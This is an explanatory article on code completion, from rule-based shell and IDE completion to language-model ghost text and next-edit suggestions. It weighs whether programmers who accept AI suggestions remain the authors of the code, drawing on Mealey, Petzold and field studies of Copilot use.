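# Tab completion and code autocomplete as a standard for judging AI suggestions in programming

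## What happens when a programmer presses Tab?

Code completion is a feature of programming tools that suggests the rest of what a programmer has begun to type. Pressing a key, usually Tab, inserts the suggestion. In an early version, around 1964, the Berkeley Timesharing System completed a command as soon as the letters typed could mean only one thing. A few years later, the TENEX operating system did this only when the user pressed a key. In 1996, Microsoft added completion of the names inside a program to a mainstream code editor. In the 2020s, editors began to suggest whole lines and functions, which the programmer can also accept with Tab. These suggestions come from a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next.

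People generally agree that a programmer who lets the editor finish a variable name wrote the code, but they disagree about whether this holds when a language model supplied the code. The answer depends partly on how the completion tool works, because pressing Tab can insert text from very different sources.

Take a shop whose software has a short function, in the language Python, that totals a customer's orders:

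```python
def customer_total(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order.amount
    return total
```

Each order's `amount` field holds its price. The function starts at zero, adds the amounts one by one and returns the sum. A programmer could type all of this or press Tab at several points, with very different amounts of help from each.

### Completing names that already exist

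The oldest of these tools in daily use is Tab completion in the shell, the program that reads typed commands. Suppose a folder holds two files whose names begin with "o", `orders_march.csv` and `orders_may.csv`. The programmer types `sort o` and presses Tab. The shell extends this to `sort orders_ma` and stops, because the two names differ at the next letter. The programmer adds an "r" and presses Tab again, and the shell completes the name `orders_march.csv`.

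Tab completion works from the fragment before the cursor and its place in the command. According to GNU's *Letting Readline Type For You*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, the shell first looks for completion rules specific to the command. If it finds none, it goes by the first character. A dollar sign means a variable, a tilde a user name, and an at sign the name of a computer. If none of those apply, it tries command names, then file names. There is hardly any ranking, since a name either begins with the typed letters or does not. GNU's *How Completing Works*, a companion page, states that the tool must have the full list of possible completions before it can complete anything.

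Code editors apply the same principle to source code, which a background program called a language service analyses continuously. In VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, typing the dot in `order.` opens a list of everything that can follow it, and each further letter shortens the list. Matching can be loose. VS Code's *IntelliSense* gives the example of "cra", which brings up `createApplication`. The editor preselects the first entry, and Tab or Enter inserts it. In editors from the software company JetBrains, Enter also inserts the chosen name, but Tab inserts it and overwrites the characters to the right of the cursor.

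*Code completion*, a design document for the language service of Google's programming language Dart, describes how the service builds such a list. The service collects every name that the code at that point may refer to and every keyword that the grammar allows there, then drops those that do not match the typed letters. It sorts the rest by a relevance score, a weighted average of several features that the developers tested for their effect on the ranking. The list is deliberately broad. The developers liked the idea of restricting it to names whose type fits the expression, but had no efficient way to do it. They also limited most suggestions to a single name and leave longer ones to AI.

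Rules of this kind can find the valid names but are poor at guessing which one the programmer wants. Aye and Kaiser (2020), in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, tested this on a large company's Dart code. Type analysis alone put the right word first in about 5% of cases and in the top five in 12.5%. Their small neural model put it first in 71% and in the top five in 89%. They therefore proposed using the analysis to list the valid names and the model to rank them. When the programmer is reading a field of an object, as in `order.`, their design discards any word that the model suggests but the analysis doesn't list.

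In the example, the programmer has typed `total += order.am`. The list shrinks to `amount`, and Tab supplies the last four letters. In ordinary completion like this, the tool offers names or fragments that already exist in the program, its libraries or the file system, and it finds them using rules rather than a language model.

### Ghost text from a language model

In AI completion, a language model generates new code at the cursor while the programmer types, so it does not need a finished list. The editor displays the code as ghost text, a grey preview that is not yet part of the file. Pressing Tab accepts the preview, and further typing dismisses it. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, is the best-documented example.

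The process starts when the programmer pauses. No written request is needed because, as the University of Delaware's teaching guide *Autocomplete* puts it, "The act of typing is the prompt." VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes the next steps. The editor first tries to avoid calling the model. If the latest letters match the suggestion already on screen, it keeps showing that suggestion. Otherwise it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits, and then for an unfinished request from the previous keystroke. If all of this fails, it assembles a new prompt, the text that the model receives, from the current file, other open files and the wider project.

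The prompt usually includes code on both sides of the cursor, since programmers often work in the middle of a file. Engineers call this task fill-in-the-middle, and models need special training to do it. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a 2025 account of a new Copilot model, reports that general chat models do it badly, inserting text at the wrong spot, repeating the code before the cursor or overwriting the code after it. By contrast, *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a JetBrains model that runs on the programmer's own computer and receives only the code above the cursor, preceded by the file's type and path.

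The model then predicts the continuation piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or common sequences; in the JetBrains model the whole phrase `for i in range(` can be a single token. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given everything before it. The probability of a sequence S of tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product of these steps:

p(S) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

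Suppose the programmer has typed the function as far as `for order in orders:` and started a new line. If the model gives `total` a probability of 0.8, then `+=` 0.9, `order` 0.9 and `.amount` 0.7, the line scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.45. These probabilities are made up, but real scores are calculated the same way. Trying every possible sequence would take far too long, so the JetBrains tool keeps a few of the most probable beginnings, extends each by one token per round for at most 20 rounds, and considers only candidates that reach the end of a line.

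Editors usually filter or adjust a model's output before showing it. Semenkin and colleagues remove dangerous commands, passwords and other secrets, profanity, and anything with a low score. The last and slowest filter runs the editor's own code inspections on the remaining candidates and rejects those that refer to unknown names, mix incompatible types or pass the wrong number of arguments. If the inspections don't produce a result in time, the programmer sees no suggestion. In their tests, this strictness removed only 1% of the valuable suggestions. VS Code adjusts indentation and style and chooses whether to show one line or several, and some products use a separate model to decide whether to show anything.

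The remaining suggestion appears in grey. The programmer can accept all of it, accept only the next word or line, or dismiss it with Escape. JetBrains adds a short delay before showing a suggestion because Tab also indents code, and a programmer pressing Tab to indent a line might otherwise accept a suggestion that had just appeared.

For the unfinished loop, the ghost text is the obvious line `total += order.amount`. It is longer than a field name, but the code above leaves little else to write. Now suppose the programmer has typed only the first line, `def customer_total(orders):`, and pauses. The preview might be ten lines long:

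```python
    """Return the total for a customer's orders."""
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order.amount
        count += 1
    if count >= 10:
        total = total * 0.95
    total = round(total, 2)
    return total
```

Pressing Tab once accepts the whole suggestion. The code gives customers with ten or more orders a 5% discount, which the description in the first line omits. It also rounds only once, at the end, using Python's built-in `round`, which turns 0.125 into 0.12 rather than 0.13 because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. A shop might well want both rules, but the programmer didn't ask for either, and the suggestion doesn't mark them as decisions.

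### Why the model has to be small and fast

All of this has to happen within a pause in typing. Aye and Kaiser worked to a limit of 100 milliseconds, up to which users perceive a response as instantaneous. Programmers tolerate somewhat longer delays for whole lines. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that developers using CodeCompose, Meta's internal tool, were content with 300 to 500 milliseconds but not with more than a second, and that they accepted fewer suggestions as the delay grew.

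Longer suggestions take more time because the model runs once for every token. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, a line of ten tokens takes a tenth of a second and a function of a hundred tokens takes a second. Any keystroke that changes the file in the meantime can make the suggestion obsolete. When Meta extended CodeCompose to several lines, large suggestions could take over two seconds, and the editor discarded each one at the next keystroke or cursor movement, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024). As a result, many would never have appeared on screen.

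Larger models are also slower because they do more arithmetic per token, and a model that runs on the programmer's own machine uses memory that other programs need. Aye and Kaiser's model initially took 179 milliseconds per request. Storing its parameters less precisely cut that to 109, and they concluded that the model was already as large as it could be. They also found it impractical to build words from fragments, because a list of 56 suggestions would require at least 28 predictions, and each would have to take less than 3.6 milliseconds. Hardware and software have since improved a great deal. By late 2023 the JetBrains team could show a suggestion in about 50 milliseconds on a fast laptop, but their model had only 100 million parameters and had been compressed from nearly 400 megabytes to a little over 100.

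Running the model on a remote server eases the memory problem, but the time limit remains. Kevin Merchant of GitHub and Yu Hu of Microsoft reported in 2025 that, for Copilot's edit suggestions, small general models were fast but poor and large ones were accurate but too slow, so they trained a specialised model. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) describes another approach to speed, which is to predict edits with a diffusion model rather than generate them token by token. For now, the model behind the Tab key is generally much weaker than the one available in a chat window, and it has no time for long reasoning.

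Small delays still matter in current products. Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, tested a technique that guesses the opening of the model's answer so the model can confirm several tokens in one run. With an older, less suitable guess, suggestions took 11% longer to appear and users accepted about 8% fewer of them. The teams also show the first part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and the rest progressively.

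### Suggestions for the next edit

Completion adds text at the cursor, but much of programming is changing existing text, often in several places. Suppose the programmer adds a second parameter, `currency`, to `customer_total`. Every line that calls the function now lacks a value. A next-edit suggestion is a proposed change elsewhere in the code that the tool predicts from the programmer's recent edits. In this case, the tool would suggest adding the missing value to a call sixty lines further down.

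The main new input is the programmer's recent edits. The prompt that the Microsoft teams describe contains snippets of code the programmer recently viewed, the current file with numbered lines, a record of the latest changes and the cursor position. It ends with an instruction to continue the programmer's work.

A model needs examples of people editing to learn to predict the next edit. Merchant and Hu first used pull requests, the packages of finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model suggested too few changes to unfinished code, because pull requests don't show the steps that led to the finished change. Training on recordings of volunteers programming fixed this. In *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) then trained a second model to predict where the next edit would be, while the first wrote the change. They turned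 each cursor movement in such recordings into a training example. Later in training, they rewarded the second model for choosing a line close to where the programmer actually went.

A distant change may be off the screen, so VS Code shows a small box near the cursor with an excerpt from one of the affected lines. The first press of Tab then moves the cursor to the proposed edit, and the second accepts it. Escape dismisses it. Nearby edits can appear as ghost text, as a struck-out word with its replacement, or as old and new versions side by side.

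In the system that the Microsoft teams published in November 2026, a single model handles completion, nearby edits and distant ones. It returns a list of patches, each with a file, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. The editor shows the first patch and stores the rest, so each can appear right after the programmer accepts the one before it, without another call to the model. The teams call this "tab-tab-tab". They kept an existing delay of 200 milliseconds before stored suggestions appear, because text that pops up too quickly can interrupt typing. In an experiment, removing the delay sped up display by about 9% but did not significantly increase the number of accepted suggestions.

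Next-edit suggestions can also replace what the programmer has typed, whereas completion traditionally builds on it. In one of the teams' illustrations, the programmer has typed `Fa`. The earlier system, which always tried completion first, extends this to `FastingPenguin`, while the unified model replaces it with `Fish`.

### What the tool has checked

The shell completes only the names of files that exist, and an editor working from its analysis of the program completes `order.am` only to a field that exists, because each tool picks from a list it has already compiled. The programmer could still pick the wrong field if orders had both an `amount` and an `amount_due`, since the editor would offer both. For languages it cannot analyze, VS Code falls back on words that occur in the text, which may not be the names of anything.

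A language model by itself offers no such guarantee. Its scores measure how probable a piece of text is, and a probable name may not exist. GitHub's engineers describe a model that wrote `dataet` where the program had `dataset`. A model can also call a function that sounds as though it belongs in a library but isn't there. Aye and Kaiser saw two remedies. The model can be limited to ranking names that the analysis has already approved, or a filter can remove invalid suggestions afterwards. JetBrains chose the second, and its inspections restore much of the old guarantee for AI completion.

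They do not show that the code is right. Every name in the ten-line version of `customer_total` exists, the types agree, and the code runs without error. A quick test might not reveal the problem either. The documentation for VS Code suggests that new users let Copilot complete a function called `sumNumbers` and then try it on three short lists, including an empty one. A similar test of `customer_total` on three orders with whole-number prices would pass, because the discount starts at the tenth order and whole-number prices need no rounding. The documentation also tells users to check the libraries, function calls and behaviour in a suggestion before accepting it.

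### Chat assistants, coding agents and the acceptance rate

Most editors also offer two other kinds of AI tool besides completion. One is a chat assistant, usually in a panel next to the code, which answers questions and requests written in ordinary language. The programmer has to describe what they want, and can ask for explanations or corrections before using the answer.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits several files and runs commands by itself from a written request. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) traces the development from rule-based editor services to such agents, and gives Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent as examples. With an agent, the programmer typically reviews a finished set of changes instead of a preview at the cursor.

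The usual measure of AI completion is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts. If an editor shows 200 suggestions in a day and the programmer presses Tab on 60, the rate is 30%, which is about what JetBrains reports for its cloud-based completion in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). The other 140 include both rejected and ignored suggestions. The Microsoft teams count an unaccepted suggestion as dismissed only if the programmer explicitly rejects it. Otherwise they count it as ignored, which can mean that the programmer just kept typing.

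The acceptance rate depends on which suggestions the tool displays as well as on the quality of the model. JetBrains displays only a third of the suggestions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. The rate also ignores length, so one Tab on `total += order.amount` counts as much as one Tab on the ten lines with the discount. GitHub found that tuning Copilot for a high acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and it now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. The Microsoft teams check this after 30 seconds and again after five minutes.

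## Why is ordinary completion used as a standard for AI suggestions?

Ordinary completion is an attractive standard because people already agree on how to treat it. Programmers have used it for decades without anyone asking them to credit the editor, and some software projects explicitly exempt it from their rules on AI-generated code. If AI completion is the same kind of tool, it should be judged the same way.

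### Mealey's argument

Rob Mealey, in *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle*, makes this comparison while defending the word "autocomplete" against people who hear it as an insult. He begins with the spellchecker, which predicts the word a writer meant from the letters typed, and then autocomplete, which predicts it from the letters typed so far. He calls both "cognitive prosthetics" because they let people use words they could not have spelled. He then says that a programmer who uses tab completion in a modern editor wrote the code, and that nobody disputes this, even though "The machine produced most of the characters."

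Mealey places language models in the same lineage as earlier autocomplete because they predict the next token from the text they receive, even when they complete "entire concepts and entire implementations". He mainly objects to the term "artificial intelligence" and leaves the conclusion about authorship mostly implicit. It is that if programmers remain the authors of their code when they press Tab to accept an ordinary completion, they should also remain so when they accept a language model's suggestion.

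His premise about the characters is plausible. In *When Code Completion Fails*, Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues (2019) examined code that developers were writing in C#. Names made up about a third of the words and symbols but roughly three quarters of the characters, because they averaged nearly ten characters each. An editor that completes most names after a letter or two can therefore produce most of the text. If authorship depended on typing most of the characters, programmers who used such editors would have lost it long before language models arrived.

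The lineage from ordinary completion to AI suggestions is not entirely straightforward, because the shell and the early editors worked by rules and statistical prediction came later. Aye and Kaiser trace a line from a 2009 proposal to rank suggestions with machine learning, through models that count short sequences of words, to neural networks.

Even if AI suggestions developed directly from ordinary completion, that would not settle who wrote the code. Coding agents also predict tokens, so the same reasoning would make someone who requests a whole program in one sentence its author in the same sense as someone who completes a field name. Few people would accept that. The argument has to depend on what the programmer contributes, however the suggestion is generated.

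Mealey himself cautions that anyone who has reviewed the first submission from a junior developer who has a new professional editor knows that completion can be "horribly abused". He doesn't describe the abuse, but an obvious form is picking names from the list because they look right, which is bad programming even when the tool is ordinary completion.

### What the argument needs

Mealey takes the agreement about tab completion as given and doesn't explain it. The explanation that follows is a reconstruction, not his own. When a programmer types `order.am` and lets the editor finish `order.amount`, four things are normally true:

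1. Prior intent: the programmer already knew what to write, and the tool only saved the typing.
2. Effective checking: the programmer can see whether the suggestion is right, and rejects it if it is wrong.
3. Little influence on the code: without the tool, the programmer would have written much the same thing.
4. Understanding of the result: the programmer knows what the accepted code does and could explain or change it.

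A suggestion can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A programmer may understand every line of a suggested function and approve of it, even though they would never have designed it that way. This meets the second and fourth conditions but not the first or third. Another programmer may know exactly what they want, accept thirty lines that resemble it and miss a mistake in the middle, which meets the first condition but not the second.

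The four conditions also apply to each press of the Tab key rather than to a product as a whole. An AI completion can meet all four when it finishes an obvious line, and even ordinary completion may meet none if the programmer guesses which name to pick from the menu.

Saying that a programmer "wrote the code" implies both credit and responsibility for it. Of the conditions, prior intent and little influence mainly support credit, because they mean the ideas came from the programmer. Checking and understanding mainly support responsibility, because they mean the programmer can answer for the code. Someone who copies a colleague's function into a program deserves little credit for it but may be fully responsible for putting it there.

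Mealey might not accept prior intent as a condition. He says he doesn't mind if a writer had never heard of a word until a predictive model suggested it, as long as the word makes sense and adds something. He wants the work to be made with care. This is a reasonable test of quality, but it doesn't establish authorship, because a programmer who carefully chooses a colleague's function still didn't write it.

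### Completing a phrase and continuing beyond it

*The Era of Tab Continuation* (Allen Pike, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the Tab key. In traditional completion, the user starts a word or phrase and the tool offers the rest. Pike's code editor finishes the name `InfoRow`, and a browser turns "slo" into the address of a site the user often visits. Newer tools can also "tab-continue", or propose work the user has not started. When Pike changes one part of a program in Cursor, an AI code editor, it proposes the remaining changes as next-edit suggestions. Cursor takes into account recent edits, copied text, nearby formatting, common code patterns and errors found by automatic checks.

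In completion, the letters already typed are evidence of the programmer's choice and rule out nearly everything else, whereas in continuation the tool has to infer that choice from the surrounding work.

Sometimes it is safe to infer that a user intended an edit they never began. Pike argues that much office work is "follow-through", meaning steps that any alert observer would expect next. If someone renames a spreadsheet column from "Average" to "Total", the formula below should change from an average to a sum. The first edit implies the second, so the user's prior intent can reasonably extend to both. Pike quotes a similar claim from Michael Truell of Cursor, who says that a programmer's next five minutes of work are sometimes predictable, and that the programmer could approve each step in turn and "tap through these big changes".

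When the existing code leaves several options open, a suggestion that continues it may not match anything the programmer already intended. For example, the name and parameter of `customer_total` don't determine whether frequent customers get a discount. A tool that fills in the body has to include a discount or leave it out, and a programmer who had not thought about discounts has no earlier intention to compare with the result. It is then also doubtful that the suggestion had little influence, because the programmer might have written something different.

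Longer suggestions are also harder to check. A programmer can recognise a familiar name at a glance, but has to read ten lines and work out what they do. Approving one step after another, as Truell describes, leaves little time for this, although it would suit a series of routine changes. The effect on understanding is less direct. A programmer who already had the code in mind understood it before the suggestion appeared, while one who didn't can understand it only by reading it.

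Pike's distinction is not the same as the one between ordinary and AI tools. A language model can complete a half-typed line, and an ordinary editor that lists names after a bare dot is often offering them to a programmer who has not chosen one yet.

### Search, compilation and pair programming

Tab completion is one of several possible comparisons. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot and similar tools as "a sort of advanced autocomplete" but examines three other analogies at length. The paper is mainly about how programming with these tools works, but each analogy also implies something about responsibility.

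Another comparison is with searching the web for code. In both cases the programmer starts with a rough description, does not know what form the answer will take, and may have to repair the result. Someone who copies code from a forum is responsible for choosing and adapting it but did not write it, so the programmer gets less credit under this analogy than under tab completion. A search result usually has a visible source, often with comments from other programmers. A model's suggestion comes without these, and the programmer cannot easily tell whether it is new or repeats something from the training data. The programmer therefore has the same duty to judge the code as after a search, but less information for doing so.

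A compiler translates source code into a form that the computer can run. Nobody credits it with the resulting software, and programmers seldom read its output. Compilers translate correctly almost every time and consistently give the same output for the same input. Sarkar and colleagues find that using a model differs from compiling because the programmer has to check the generated code, and so still needs to know the language it is in. If the model were a kind of compiler, with the programmer's description as its source code, the programmer would be the full author and would hardly need to check anything.

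They also report a distinction that the computer scientist Tony Hoare drew in conversation. A compiler targets a finite set of valid programs, while infinitely many programs may satisfy a specification. For example, "Return the total for a customer's orders" is a loose specification, because programs with and without a discount could both arguably satisfy it.

GitHub has marketed Copilot with a third analogy, as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people work on the same code, with a "driver" writing the individual statements and a "navigator" planning the larger structure. If Copilot were the driver, the programmer could leave the details to it, and the two would share the credit. Sarkar and colleagues consider the similarity superficial, because the programmer still has to check individual statements. Researchers also attribute much of the success of human pairs to talking,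 since each partner has to justify decisions to the other. A suggestion at the cursor requires no such conversation. Sarkar and colleagues cite a preliminary experiment with 21 people, in which programmers wrote more lines with Copilot than with a human partner but later deleted more of them. Sharing responsibility is also a problem, because a model can't be asked to answer for a mistake as a human partner can.

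Tab completion requires more of the programmer than compilation does, because the programmer is expected to look at each suggestion before accepting it. It also gives the programmer more credit than search or pair programming does. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that none of these three analogies fits, and that AI assistance is a distinct way of programming that affects debugging, testing and learning more deeply than autocomplete does. They based this partly on the experiences of programmers using the tools of 2021 and 2022, which made far more mistakes than current ones. With better models, checks find errors less often, but suggestions still come without a source, and the model still fills gaps in a vague description with decisions the programmer didn't make.

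### Petzold's complaint about IntelliSense

Some programmers did not see ordinary completion as a neutral typing aid when it was new, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. In an October 2005 talk, *Does Visual Studio Rot the Mind?*, Charles Petzold told a group of developers in New York that IntelliSense, Microsoft's completion feature, was "dictating the way we program". Petzold had written a standard book on programming for Windows, and he used IntelliSense constantly.

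His main example is the order in which people write code. The feature could suggest only names that already existed, so it worked best if the programmer defined every variable and function before using it. This favoured starting with small routines and building upwards, although programmers had long debated whether to start with the overall structure instead. Within each routine, it favoured writing from the first line to the last.

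Petzold once ignored this order by typing the name of a variable, `id`, before he had defined it. When he typed a space after it, the editor replaced it with `IDataGridColumnStyleEditingNotificationService`, the name of a component he had never used. The replacement was valid code but plainly not what he meant. He could undo it with Ctrl-Z, which he said had become one of the most important key combinations in modern Windows software.

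He also thought that the feature was "making us dumber". By his count, Microsoft's .NET library had over 45,000 public methods (functions that belong to an object) and 15,000 public properties (values attached to an object), too many for anyone to memorise. He scrolled through the list for a familiar name or something that might do the job, instead of finding out exactly which one he needed. He said his code was no longer "coming entirely from my head".

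Petzold also criticised another feature of the same editor, which generated code for windows and buttons when the programmer arranged them on the screen. It named the buttons `button1`, `button2` and so on, and he noticed that Microsoft's own sample code often kept those names. It also made every button accessible to the whole class, which he considered poor practice. A programmer writing by hand could have created ten similar buttons with a short loop. Generated code with questionable design decisions was therefore part of everyday programming well before language models, though it did not come from name completion.

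His account bears on all four conditions. He scrolled for something suitable, which means his intent was incomplete, the `id` episode required a correction, the order of writing changed, and he remembered less of the library. He is only one expert and measured none of these effects, but he was an experienced user who said he could not give up the tool. *The Cognitive Style of Visual Studio*, a reply on the programming blog Coding Horror, called the talk a great essay and interpreted its central idea as being that tools should not dictate a programmer's skills.

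### What programmers find in a list

A library's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and objects it makes available to other programs. How these are organised affects what programmers discover. In *The implications of method placement on API learnability* (2008), Stylos and Myers studied how the designer's choice of which object each method belongs to affects how easily programmers learn an API. They found that programmers often started exploring from one main object and were slower to find other objects that its methods did not mention.

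One study uses an email library as its example. If the designer attaches the `send` method to the mail server, the programmer writes `mailServer.send(mailMessage)`. A programmer who starts with the message and types `mailMessage.` will then not see `send` in the completion list. If the designer attaches the method to the message instead, it appears immediately. The study concerned exploration in general, not just completion, but the list after the dot is one of the main ways to explore. The designer's decision about where to put a method can thus affect which solution the programmer finds first.

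The order of the list also matters. *Source Code Recommender Systems* (2023) surveyed 80 practitioners, of whom 85% used only the completion built into their editor. When asked how many suggestions they were willing to inspect, 95% said at most the first five, and 56% said only the first three. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that few programmers would see a valid name in twentieth place. Early rankings could be poor. According to Aye and Kaiser, the Eclipse editor used to give priority to the general methods that every Java object has, whatever object the programmer was working with.

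### Field studies before language models

Researchers also recorded how programmers used completion in their daily work. Mărășoiu, Church and Blackwell (2015), in *An empirical investigation of code completion usage by professional software developers*, found that developers used it to write code faster and more correctly, but left a large fraction of the suggestions unused. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025), summarizing the study, adds that they often discarded suggestions from APIs they did not know. This is some evidence that programmers used completion selectively.

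The developers, who worked in Dart, also used completion to find errors in their own code. If an expected name was missing from the list, they inferred that something earlier in the program was wrong. Similarly, when IntelliSense showed nothing, Petzold realized that he had forgotten to connect a library. A language model doesn't provide this check, because it can produce a plausible name that doesn't exist. Sarkar and colleagues describe a developer who accepted the field name `accessTokenSecret` from Copilot and spent a long time debugging before discovering that the real name was `accessSecret`.

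The most detailed figures come from Hellendoorn and colleagues, who used recordings of 86 developers working in Visual Studio for about two weeks each. The recordings contained nearly 200,000 completion events. Developers applied a suggestion in 24% of them and cancelled 20%. The other 56% ended when the developer typed more letters to narrow the list, so these figures can't be compared with an AI tool's acceptance rate. The team could fully reconstruct 15,245 applied completions, from 66 developers.

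In about 40% of those, the developer had not typed any of the name before the list opened. The share was over half for method calls but only 6% for local variables, the temporary names inside a function. Hellendoorn and colleagues take this as a sign that developers were often unsure which method they wanted. Bruch, Monperrus and Mezini also observed in *Learning from Examples to Improve Code Completion Systems* (2009) that developers often don't know exactly which method to use.

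An empty prefix does not prove that the programmer is uncertain, because someone who knows that `amount` will be near the top of a short list has no reason to type any of it. Completion times help to separate these cases. Half of the completions took less than 0.93 seconds, which suggests that the developer recognised a name they already had in mind. The slowest 10% each took more than 3.76 seconds and together accounted for over half of all the time spent on completion. Completing a local variable took about one second on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for a method call and 3.1 for a field. Developers therefore usually seem to use completion to save typing, and in a minority of cases, mostly involving APIs, to search.

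Jin and Servant (2018) found in the same recordings that longer lists also slowed people down. But in Hellendoorn and colleagues' statistical model, the number of options explained only 0.5% of the variation in time, compared with 12.8% for the identity of the developer.

Completion may even have changed the names programmers invented. Completed names averaged 9.87 characters, compared with 9.06 for names picked at random from the same files. Developers may have used completion more for long names, and they may also have chosen longer, more descriptive names because they knew they would not have to type them in full. The longest completed names were variables from the developers' own projects, which they could name as they liked. The researchers thought both effects probably played a part but could not separate them without a controlled trial.

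Fischer and Hanenberg (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Type Systems and Code Completion*, ran a randomised trial, though on a different question. They compared two programming languages, JavaScript and TypeScript, each with and without completion. TypeScript, which lets programmers declare what kind of value each variable holds, made an API much easier to use. Completion had a marginal effect that fell just short of statistical significance. This makes a dramatic benefit unlikely, but it does not show that programmers wrote the same code with and without completion. In a later survey, *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion* (2023), 72% of practitioners said they often used completion, but only half found programming laborious without it.

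We can learn little from this about Mealey's junior developers. *Do Software Engineers Use Autocompletion Features Differently Than Other Developers?* (2018) compared software engineers with researchers, hobbyists and students, and found no significant difference in how they used completion. It studied only 35 people, so it could easily have missed one. Similar use would not rule out abuse either, because a beginner can press Tab as often as an expert while understanding much less.

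### Influence without loss of authorship

The evidence weakens the claim that ordinary completion is neutral more than it weakens Mealey's argument. Completion typed what programmers had already chosen, but it also sometimes helped them choose, and the library's design and the list's order affected which names they considered. Even so, Petzold did not deny that he had written his own programs. People can evidently accept some outside influence on code and still regard the programmer as its author.

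Supporters of AI suggestions can fairly argue that if ordinary completion never met the conditions perfectly, it would be unreasonable to demand that AI completion do so. The third condition requires only that influence be small.

But an ordinary completion list had limited influence. Each entry was usually one name for something already defined, and the programmer still had to write the conditions, loops and arithmetic around it. An AI completion can contain all of those, including decisions such as a discount for frequent customers. Evidence that the older tool had some influence therefore does not show that the newer one has about the same amount, which depends on how programmers use it.

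Petzold also worried that he remembered less of the library each year. He could be right about this even if everyone agrees that he wrote the program. The recordings from Visual Studio could not test whether developers' memory declined, because they contain the developers' selections and timings but not what they could have written without the list.

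## How do programmers use AI suggestions while they work?

The first condition, prior intent, is that the programmer knew what to write before the suggestion appeared. An editor can't record this, because it logs only what people type and accept. Researchers have therefore watched people program with Copilot, asked them to think aloud and questioned them afterwards. Most of these observations date from 2022, when Copilot ran on a much weaker model than it does now, so the exact figures are out of date. The behaviour researchers saw still helps to tell when the programmer has a plan and when the tool supplies one.

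### Acceleration and exploration

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers, 15 from universities and five from industry. Nine had used Copilot before. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a task while talking through what they were doing, and then answered questions. The tasks were to write a chat server, write the matching client, generate and plot number sequences, and solve a text puzzle from a programming competition.

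The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without a hypothesis, label what they see in the recordings and look for patterns. After eight sessions they noticed two ways of using Copilot and designed the last two tasks to examine them more closely. They stopped at 20 people because new sessions no longer surprised them.

In acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there faster. One participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted `client_conn.send_message()`, which is much like completing `order.am`. Another called Copilot "an intelligent autocomplete" and said, "I already have the line of code in mind". People usually reached this mode by breaking the task into small steps they understood well. Understanding the algorithm mattered more than knowing the language. One participant who was not very comfortable with Python could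 still accelerate because they knew what the program had to do.

In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find possible next steps. Participants explored when they didn't know where to start or when code behaved unexpectedly. They often wrote a comment describing what they wanted. Such comments made up 57% of their prompts in exploration but only 13% in acceleration, where most suggestions appeared as they typed code. Many also opened a separate pane with up to ten alternatives and picked out the parts they liked. One accepted a 40-line block because it was "close enough to what I want that I can modify it".

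Programmers who are exploring have a goal but don't know what code will achieve it. Someone who asks for a histogram, for example, knows roughly what it should look like but not which library functions draw it. Exploration is therefore closer to searching the web than to tab completion. One participant said they would otherwise have searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for what Copilot gave them.

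The participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating, so exploration took about 70% of their time interacting with Copilot. A single exploratory interaction takes much longer than accepting the end of a line, so this doesn't mean that 70% of the suggestions lacked prior intent. The choice of tasks also matters, because everyone who worked on the two tasks with unfamiliar libraries spent more time exploring. On the puzzle, a participant who worked out the algorithm early accelerated for 15.8 minutes and explored for only 3.4. People who used the language professionally, or had used Copilot before, also spent relatively more time accelerating. A developer working on a familiar program may well have prior intent most of the time.

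Barke and colleagues then looked at five videos of programmers streaming their work with Copilot, and found the same two modes. One streamer, while debugging, was "not sure if they are my bugs or Copilot's bugs". A programmer would be unlikely to have this doubt about an editor that had only completed their variable names.

### How programmers recognise the code they want

In acceleration, people accepted or rejected most suggestions very quickly by looking for function names, variable names or control structures, such as loops and branches, that they expected to see. Barke and colleagues call this pattern matching. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion built around a loop because they wanted a recursive function, one that calls itself. Another described comparing each suggestion with a mental picture of the code, and trusting it more the closer it matched. Pattern matching is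 evidence of prior intent, because it requires the programmer to already have an expectation to compare the suggestion with.

However, the programmer's expectation is often less detailed than the suggestion. Someone writing `customer_total` expects a loop over the orders, an addition and a `return`. The ten-line version with the discount has all of these, so it could easily pass a quick comparison. Barke and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which programmers who had briefly seen a piece of code answered questions about its control flow better than questions about its data or logic. An unwanted discount is part of the logic, so a programmer who glances at the suggestion could notice the loop and miss the discount.

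Many participants avoided this problem by refusing long suggestions. One dismissed 16 lines after four seconds with "Oh God, no." Another, who wanted a single call to `startswith`, accepted a much longer suggestion and deleted everything except the first line. Others felt compelled to read whatever appeared and lost their train of thought. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, and all three gave distraction as a reason.

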